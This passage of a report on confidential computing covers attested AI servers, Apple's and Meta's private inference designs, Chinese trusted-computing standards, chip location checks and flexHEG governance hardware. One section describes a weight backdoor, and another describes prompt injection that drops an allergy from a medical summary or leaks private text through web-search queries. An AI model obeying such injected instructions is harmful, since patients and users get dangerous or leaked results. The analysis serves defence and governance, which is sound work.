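NVIDIA treats most physical attacks as out of scope and advises operators to keep the servers in secure data centres. This protects the hospital from outsiders but leaves the AI company exposed to the hospital, which owns the building. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel's fifth-generation Xeon, one of the supported processors. An owner who repeated that attack could use an unprotected machine to receive the decryption key for the weights.

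A hospital is unlikely to try this, but a competitor of the AI company might. The company therefore has to either consider who the customer is before it ships its most valuable model or insist that a neutral host keep the server.

### When an update changes the measurements

Suppose the hospital updates its GPU driver. The evidence no longer matches the reference values, so the next time the pod starts, the key service refuses the key and the model does not load. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* sets out the work that each kind of change requires:

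| What changes | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Firmware, host kernel, GPU driver or confidential runtime | Confirm that the new combination is supported and update the reference values |
| The virtual machine's system image, its policy or the model server | Measure the new version, approve it and keep the old values in case of a rollback |
| Container image, weights or encryption key | Register the new hashes, update the release rules and retire old keys |
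| Verifier or key service | Test it with evidence that should pass and evidence that should fail |

The safest order is to register the new values, install the update and then remove the old values. Keeping the old values for longer makes it easy to undo a bad update, but an attacker could then reinstall a flawed version and still obtain the weights.

In an emergency, the company can also stop releasing the key. This prevents new pods from loading the model, but it does not remove the key or the weights from a server that is already running. Removing them requires shutting down the pod, which the hospital controls.

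### EnclaveX: keeping keys from the cluster's administrator

A Kubernetes administrator can normally use *kubectl exec* to open a command line inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues point out that in a confidential container, this would give the administrator full rights inside the virtual machine, where memory encryption no longer helps.

In NVIDIA's architecture, a fixed policy inside the virtual machine blocks such commands. The evidence covers this policy, so a hospital that loosened it would not get the key. The problem remains if someone approves a policy that permits the command.

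Schambach and colleagues built EnclaveX to attest the application as well as the virtual machine:

1. The customer checks the attestation of a configuration service, which runs in its own trusted execution environment, and gives it a policy.
2. The virtual machine starts with a special kernel module, and the service checks reports from the CPU and GPU.
3. The service gives the module a signing key.
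4. The module hashes the AI application and signs the hash.
5. The service compares the hash with the policy and sends the decryption keys to the application.

An administrator who opens a command line does not receive these keys, and the team disabled the kernel functions that copy a program's memory. But the administrator's commands and the application still run on the same kernel. In its speed tests, EnclaveX added no memory encryption of its own, so someone who exploited a kernel flaw might be able to read the keys.

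The team ran 100 attestations on a server with Intel TDX and an H200 GPU. Checking the CPU and GPU took 1.161 seconds on average, and checking a minimal application took another 0.015 seconds, or 1.3% more. The standard deviation for the application check was ten times its average, so a single slow run may account for much of that average. The delay is small for a service that attests once and then runs for days.

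The tests left out important parts of the attestation chain, which the paper claims to validate in full. The standard software could not verify the Intel signature of the pre-production server, so the team skipped that step. The team also skipped GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognize, and installed the module's signing key by hand. The verifier ran on the same machine, which removed network delays.

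### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

People who use AI on a phone cannot examine the provider's software themselves, as a hospital can before it signs a contract with a supplier. Apple and Meta therefore build the check into the phone's software and let outsiders inspect what runs on the servers.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. The system's rules, set out in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, forbid any interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy protections, even to repair a serious outage. They also require *non-targetability*, meaning that an attacker should not be able to target a specific user's data.

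In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

Apple's design goes further than ordinary confidential computing in several ways. For example, confidential computing customers do not normally check the host's firmware and operating system, but Apple counts both among the components it has to trust and applies its publication rules to them too. This should make it harder for a malicious host to spy on a virtual machine through side channels.

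Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to impersonate a server. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during the summer preview.

Phones accept only software in Apple's public log, but outsiders may have to wait to inspect it. According to a copy of Apple's 2024 announcement on the German technology site ComputerBase, the wait lasts at most 90 days after a release enters the log, or less if the update becomes available sooner. Until then, the hash commits Apple to one build, but researchers may not know what that build does.

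Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading a release and running it on a Mac. Researchers can also modify and debug the software and run it with demonstration models. The developer Willison (2024) called the enforceable guarantees and public verification the most impressive part of the design, but he was responding to Apple's announcement, not testing the service.

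### Meta's Private Processing

Private Processing uses AI to summarize WhatsApp messages, suggest replies and answer questions without letting Meta read the messages. It runs on Meta's own servers, with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes how a phone connects:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it runs genuine WhatsApp software but not whose phone it is.
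2. It sends an encrypted request through a relay at the internet company Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Meta.
3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and chooses a server without knowing who is asking.
4. The server sends its attestation evidence, together with signatures from a log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains.
5. The phone checks the evidence and signatures, then sends the messages in a form that only the chosen server can decrypt.

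Meta uses the first three steps to achieve non-targetability, meaning that an insider who had compromised one server could not easily direct a particular person's messages to it.

Cloudflare's log records the hash of each important component, but outsiders cannot inspect all of them:

| Component | What eligible researchers can inspect |
|---|---|
| Programs and system images | The files themselves |
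| Lists of withdrawn components | The lists |
| Identities of approved servers | The identities |
| Models | Only the hash |
| System prompts, the standing instructions to the model | Only the hash |

Each component also has an expiry date. Meta releases new system images every week and lets old ones expire within weeks, while models last for months. It publishes the list of withdrawn components every three hours, but each signature on the list is valid for 24 hours. An attacker who stopped a server from getting the newest list might therefore be able to use a withdrawn component for up to a day.

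Meta describes the log as simple and not based on a *Merkle tree*. A Merkle tree combines all the entries into a single hash, which lets outsiders prove that nobody has removed or changed an old entry. Without one, outsiders rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

#### What the auditors found

Two security companies examined the system for Meta before it launched. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the message summaries and took 115 person-days. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Four show how a system can pass attestation and still be unsafe:

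| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the measurement | Add a setting that loaded malicious code | Reject dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware | Invent a device with access to protected memory | Verify the tables at start-up |
| The phone believed the firmware version that the server reported | Run old, vulnerable AMD firmware and claim a newer version | Read the version from AMD's signed certificate |
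| The evidence contained nothing new from the phone | Reuse a stolen report and key to impersonate a server indefinitely | Include a random number from the phone |

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were of low or informational severity, unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws came from how Meta built the system, not from the idea of a trusted execution environment, and expects other companies to repeat them. NVIDIA's documentation supports this with a warning that settings supplied by Kubernetes remain untrusted unless the operator seals them.

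The fourth fix stopped attackers from reusing old reports but did not prevent the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues later described. The design in Meta's October 2026 paper still has this weakness.

Physical access is another concern, because Meta owns both the servers and the building. After the audit, Meta restricted which processors the system accepts and began publishing their identities. An insider could still extract a key from one of the accepted processors.

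### A language model for Trusted Computing 3.0

Chinese suppliers are trying to combine the TPCM with language models. In July 2026, the Beijing company Kexin Huatai released Kxmind_TC, a language model built for security work. *Kxmind_TC可信计算技术大模型的发布带来AI系统安全新基因* (2026), a promotional article on china.com, presents it as a model for governing other models. It is meant to check whether an AI system's behaviour is expected, and the protection system is meant to enforce the result.

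The enforcement relies on functions described in the Chinese standards. The TPCM can check firmware before the processor starts, and the TSB can stop programs that break a policy. The article's broader claim that the product prevents tampering and data leaks throughout training, deployment and use is only marketing so far, since the article includes no test results or error rates. More than ten companies, including Hygon and Phytium, agreed at the launch to adapt their products and develop joint ones, which suggests that much of the integration remained to be done.

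The article concedes that existing trusted computing products offer only static protection for individual machines and don't handle the changing behaviour of models and agents well. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in another article on the same site that the TSB can already block prompt injection.

A language model might detect suspicious behaviour that no fixed list covers, but its results are less certain than those of a hash comparison. It can raise false alarms, and an attacker may be able to write text that misleads it.

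### What can go wrong on an attested server

Suppose the hospital's supplier had unknowingly shipped the model in which Papailiopoulos planted a backdoor by changing ten neurons. The supplier would have registered the hash of the altered weights, so the evidence would match, the key service would release the key and the model would load.

Some model files can also contain code that runs when a server opens them. Meta avoids this with a format that holds only weights, but the format would not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

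A sound model can still follow a malicious prompt. A letter from another clinic might contain hidden instructions to leave an allergy out of the model's summary. The hardware would keep the letter and the summary secret, and the connection would be properly attested, but the doctor would still get a dangerously incomplete summary.

Data can also leave through an output that the system permits. Private Processing can search the web, for example, and the model writes the search query from the user's prompt and the conversation. The query then leaves the protected server as readable text and goes to Meta and a search company. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt, so as many as

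5 × 100 = 500 characters

can leave each time. Meta's paper argues that prompt injection cannot expose data because the features share nothing with anyone else, but web search is an exception. A hidden instruction in a conversation could try to make the model search for a phrase from a private message. Meta does not link queries to a user's identity, though the text might reveal it. Users can see each query and can turn web search off.

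The danger grows when a model can use more tools. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of steps may have an effect that nobody approved, even if each step was allowed.

Finally, anyone who controls a necessary part of the service can stop it. The hospital's administrator can shut down the pod, and the AI company can withhold the key after a restart. NVIDIA recommends running copies of the service to keep it available, which helps when a server fails but not when the same administrator or key service controls all the copies.

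### Signed models and records of training and tests

A publisher can sign a model much as it signs a program. A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. The hospital can then confirm that the files came from the publisher and that nobody has changed or replaced any of them. The signature shows who approved the model, but not what checks the publisher made first.

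A signed training record can contain hashes of the training data, the training program and the finished weights. If a company trained the model in a trusted execution environment, the hardware can sign this record, so a customer does not have to take the company's word for which data and program it used. When someone finds that a dataset was poisoned, the records show which models were trained on it. A hash identifies a dataset but does not show that its contents are accurate or safe.

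Test records give more direct evidence of how a model behaves. An outside tester could state that a model whose weights have a certain hash refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests. The hospital could compare that hash with the one its server measures to confirm that it is running the model the tester examined. The record should also identify the system prompt, tools and settings, because these affect the answers too. If the company compresses or retrains the model, the hash changes and the hospital needs a new test.

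Nobody can tell from the hash alone how the model will behave. A harmless change to one weight and a change that adds a backdoor both produce a new hash, and the hashes don't show which change is dangerous.

Even a genuine test record covers only the situations the tester tried, so it could be accurate and still miss a backdoor like Papailiopoulos's.

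## Who controls the root of trust

The hospital and the AI company can check each other's software, but both have to trust the companies that made the processors. A manufacturer's keys and lists decide which machines count as genuine:

| What the manufacturer controls | Normal use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs firmware | Approve updates | Make chips accept altered firmware |
| Key that certifies devices | Identify genuine chips | Make an ordinary computer look like a protected server |
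| Reference values | List approved code | Approve altered code, or reject sound code |
| Revocation service | Withdraw stolen keys | Make working machines fail attestation, or keep accepting a stolen key |

This could happen even if the manufacturer is honest, because a thief could steal a key or a government could order the company to use one. Customers can protect themselves from sudden changes by keeping their own copies of the reference values and the revocation list, but an old list may not include a recently stolen key.

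### The owner's objection

Critics raised this problem when the first TPMs appeared. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in his *Trusted Computing FAQ* of 2002 and 2003 that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to software and media companies. An office program, for example, could encrypt documents so that a competitor's program could not open them. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing".

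They worried about attestation as much as encryption. If owners cannot change what their computers report, an online service can refuse users because of the software they run. In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed an "owner override", which would let owners make the chip sign a false report. The chip could still warn owners about intruders, but outsiders could no longer use it to dictate their choice of software.

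An owner override would defeat confidential computing, because the server's owner is the party the customer wants to keep out. When the AI company hides its weights from the hospital, it keeps a vendor's secret from the machine's owner, as Anderson and Stallman feared. The hospital at least knows this and can refuse the contract. The same mechanism protects a cloud customer from the cloud operator, who owns the server.

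One reply from supporters of trusted computing is that owners can set the policy themselves. In Trusted Computing 3.0, for example, the owner decides which programs may run through a management centre. But this control is limited when a component accepts only its manufacturer's firmware, as NVIDIA's GPUs do.

Customers can also use an independent verifier, although it still needs the manufacturer's certificates and reference values. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders inspect the published circuits for hidden functions. Finally, owners can certify their own machines, so that a stolen manufacturer's key is not enough to add a fake machine to their fleet.

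### China's national controls

A government that buys foreign chips depends on foreign companies for all four powers in the table. China has responded by developing its own algorithms, security modules and rules for state purchases.

The national algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 reduce China's dependence on foreign cryptographic standards, but they do not change who holds the keys. A Chinese manufacturer that signs its firmware with SM2 has the same power over its customers as a foreign manufacturer that uses another algorithm.

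#### Protection levels

China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme sets security requirements according to the harm that a breach would cause. Its official rules, *信息安全等级保护管理办法*, date from 2007 and define five levels. Operators choose the level of their own systems, and the police supervise them. The current national standard, GB/T 22239-2019, describes what *trusted verification* should cover on a computing device at each level:

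| Level | Harm from a breach | What trusted verification covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to the rights of people or organizations | Boot and system programs |
| 2 | Serious harm to those rights, or harm to public order or the public interest | Also important settings and applications |
| 3 | Serious harm to public order or the public interest, or harm to national security | Also key points while applications run |
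| 4 | Especially serious harm to public order or the public interest, or serious harm to national security | Every point while applications run |
| 5 | Especially serious harm to national security | The published standard omits the details |

From level 2 upwards, the device also sends the results to a management centre. Assessors evaluate systems under the scheme using a companion standard, 中国国家标准化管理委员会's *信息安全技术 网络安全等级保护测评要求* (2019).

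The trusted-verification clauses are weaker than advocates of Trusted Computing 3.0 sometimes suggest. Most other clauses in the standard use "shall", but these state that a system "may" use a root of trust. They call for an alarm when verification fails but do not require the machine to stop. They also do not name the TPCM, so a system could use another root of trust.

#### The assessment of AI chips

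On 26 May 2026 two Chinese state bodies, one that evaluates the security of information technology and one that assesses products for protecting state secrets, published their first "secure and reliable" list for AI chips. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, names nine chips from seven companies, all at Level I:

| Company | Chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 310 and 910 |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu M530 and M890 |
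| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

These three levels, of which Level I is the lowest, are separate from those of the protection scheme. The assessment began in March 2024 with a trial guide covering CPUs, operating systems and databases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)*. Version 3.0 of the guide added AI chips.

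The assessors examine both the product and the company behind it. 聯合新聞網's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列* lists the criteria as core technology, security assurance and continued development, and says they cover design, manufacture, supply and after-sales service. Companies apply voluntarily, the assessment should take no more than 90 working days, and the result is valid for three years.

Domestic control matters a lot at the higher levels. *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026) explains that, under the newer version 4.0, the Level III assessment covers whether key steps in design and production take place in China, whether the company has the necessary intellectual property rights, and whether it can keep supplying the product. The article questions whether Hygon's CPUs, which use the x86 design under licence, could reach Level III. In the round it describes, Huawei's Ascend 950 reached Level II and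 Baidu's Kunlunxin M100 reached Level I.

The result matters commercially because government agencies and state-owned companies use the list as an unofficial catalogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Cambricon, a leading Chinese chipmaker, was not on the May list, but it did not necessarily fail, since companies choose whether to submit their chips.

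A pass therefore means that the state considers the chip and its supplier acceptable. The published criteria do not mention remote attestation, encrypted memory or resistance to physical attack. The announcement also gives only a level for each chip, so buyers cannot tell from it how well a chip would withstand an attack such as TEE.fail.

#### A more technical standard

A separate industry standard, the Cyber Security Association of China's (中国网络空间安全协会) *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), does address these questions. It took effect on 28 May 2026, two days after the announcement, and does not mention the assessment. Several chipmakers helped write it, including Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

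The standard separates what a chip must do from what it should do:

| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| A unique identifier | An identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust |
| A way to close debug ports | Resistance to side-channel attacks and fault injection |
| Checks on firmware updates, and no return to older versions | Checks on firmware at start-up |
| Protected storage for keys | A trusted execution environment for models and user data |
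| No interface that bypasses the chip's protections to reach its memory | Encryption of models with keys derived from a protected root key |

Only the requirements in the first column count towards compliance. A chip can meet the standard even if it runs altered firmware at start-up and cannot prove its identity with a certificate.

The optional tests are demanding. In the fault-injection test, the tester tries at least 10,000 times to disturb the chip as it starts. In another, the tester tries to read or change the trusted execution environment's memory through the operating system, the hypervisor or physical probes. Intel and AMD exclude most physical attacks from their guarantees, so a chip that passed this test would offer protection against physical probing that current server CPUs do not.

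### Checking where a chip is

Governments are also interested in using trusted hardware to enforce export rules. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy the chips in another country and move them to China. A *location check* is meant to detect this.

The check starts like remote attestation. A trusted server in a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The landmark measures the time this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so

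distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 450 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If someone has moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the reply must take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

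Internet traffic travels more slowly than light in a vacuum and rarely takes a straight route, so a landmark has to be fairly close to give a useful answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already has the hardware to sign the replies. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from network delays.

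A location check shows that something holding the chip's private key was near the landmark. If a smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer the check while the chip works in Shanghai. This risk is not just theoretical, because TEE.fail extracted a key from Intel's processors, though not from a GPU.

The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in a Singapore data centre, and the chips would pass every location check. Congress is considering this problem separately. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

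#### The Chip Security Act

The US *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

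The bill does not require a technical solution. The department could choose location signals or periodic inspections, for example. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could move chips beforehand, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The quoted requirement concerns detecting diversion and does not call for a remote off switch.

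The industry's public and private positions on chip tracking appear to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

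The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

China objected to these ideas before they became law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to meet US export rules for China. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

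NVIDIA denied the allegation, saying its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding such functions in future, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

The dispute mixes several functions that have very different risks:

| Function | What the chip must do | What an attacker could gain |
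|---|---|---|
| Location check | Sign a nonce and reply quickly | Information about where the chip is |
| Remote off switch | Stop when it receives a command or its licence expires | The power to stop a customer's work |
| Back door | Give an outsider secret access | Possibly the customer's data or control of the chip |

A chip can support location checks without having either of the other two functions, but customers cannot easily verify that those functions are absent. Attestation can show that an H20 runs the firmware NVIDIA approved, but that firmware is closed and NVIDIA can sign new versions. The Chinese industry standard includes a test in which the tester looks for interfaces that bypass a chip's protections and tries to get past their access checks. This test might reveal a forgotten debug port, but it would be much less likely to reveal a circuit that responds only to a secret message.

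The lack of published evidence is a good reason to doubt the specific allegation. China's wider concern is harder to dismiss, because the company that signs a chip's firmware could add a function later, and that company's government might order it to. Foreign buyers of Chinese chips have the same reason for concern. By late 2026 NVIDIA was telling investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling its H200 there, though US export policy also affected those sales.

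### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A location check verifies only where a chip is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware called *flexHEG* that could verify much more. It is meant to let rival countries verify each other's promises about AI without revealing their own models.

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, placed between the chip and the outside world. It could read all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and sign statements about them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip.

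Suppose that two countries agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. The guarantee processors in each data centre would count the operations and combine their totals. They could then sign a statement that a model had stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact figure. Other statements could cover:

- the approximate location of the chips
- the data or training methods that a developer used
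- a model's score on a safety test
- the devices on which a model may run.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a large training run from continuing without a licence, or encrypt a model so that only approved devices could load it. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set these rules. It could be the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments voting together.

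#### Which parts exist

Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings show a large gap between simple checks and the full proposal:

| Method | Readiness | What exists or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Deployable | Inspectors could start now, but cannot watch continuously |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Chips can sign replies; landmarks and rules are missing |
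| Location checks that resist tampering | Needs research | Stronger hardware is missing |
| Signed statements from flexHEG | Needs research | Open security processors exist, but not the complete system |
| Off switches inside the chip | Needs research | A detailed design exists |
| Several governments jointly approving a training run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Blackwell supports confidential computing across several GPUs at once, so the statements by Ansari and by Petrie et al. that this is not yet supported are out of date. But Blackwell's support still falls far short of what the biggest training runs need, because they use thousands of GPUs in many racks.

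Ansari also discusses using the H100's existing performance counters to measure how much computation a customer has done. This would be the cheapest method, but Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because designers built the counters for debugging. NVIDIA's confidential mode also disables those counters to protect the customer's work. A chip would need a new, protected counter to report its computation to a regulator while keeping everything else secret.

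The off switch has a more detailed design. It spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops part of the chip unless it regularly receives a signed licence. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the circuits would add about 0.5% to that count, and their size is not the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

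### Agreements between rivals

The case for such hardware is strongest when countries want to limit a dangerous kind of AI but each fears the others will cheat. Ordinary inspections could expose military or commercial secrets. Signed statements from a processor that all sides have examined could reveal less, which could make an agreement easier to accept.

The hardware must then resist a government that owns the chips and has plenty of time to attack them. This is much harder than protecting a cloud customer from a dishonest administrator. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that can withstand such an attacker, but accept that early versions might not. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, similar to nuclear inspections, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That seems more realistic, but only if the countries allow inspectors in.

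With remote control, whoever controls the licences could stop chips in another country during a crisis. A thief with the licence-signing key might be able to do the same or issue false licences. Ansari describes the objection to remote disabling as mainly political, since many states would not accept a single foreign authority with this power. Remote disabling is also a security problem, because attackers could target a single key or service whose failure could affect a whole country's AI systems.

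FlexHEG does not fully avoid this. Its designers keep the circuit that destroys a tampered chip separate, so nobody can trigger it remotely. They also suggest chips could stop working unless their firmware is updated regularly, for example every three months. Anyone who can withhold the update could then stop the chips without using that circuit.

Dividing control among several governments would make misuse harder, since no single one could change the rules or withhold a licence. But if the rules required everyone to agree, one country could block an urgent security fix. A majority vote avoids that, but a country that expects to lose the vote has little reason to install the hardware. Agreements that only verify facts avoid much of this problem, because a failed check starts an investigation rather than switching anything off.

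Any agreement would also have to cover chips from more than one country. Morgan Stanley, cited by Li, expects Chinese companies to supply 76% of China's AI chips by 2030. If that forecast is right, a mechanism built only into American chips would miss most of the computing power that an agreement with China would need to count.
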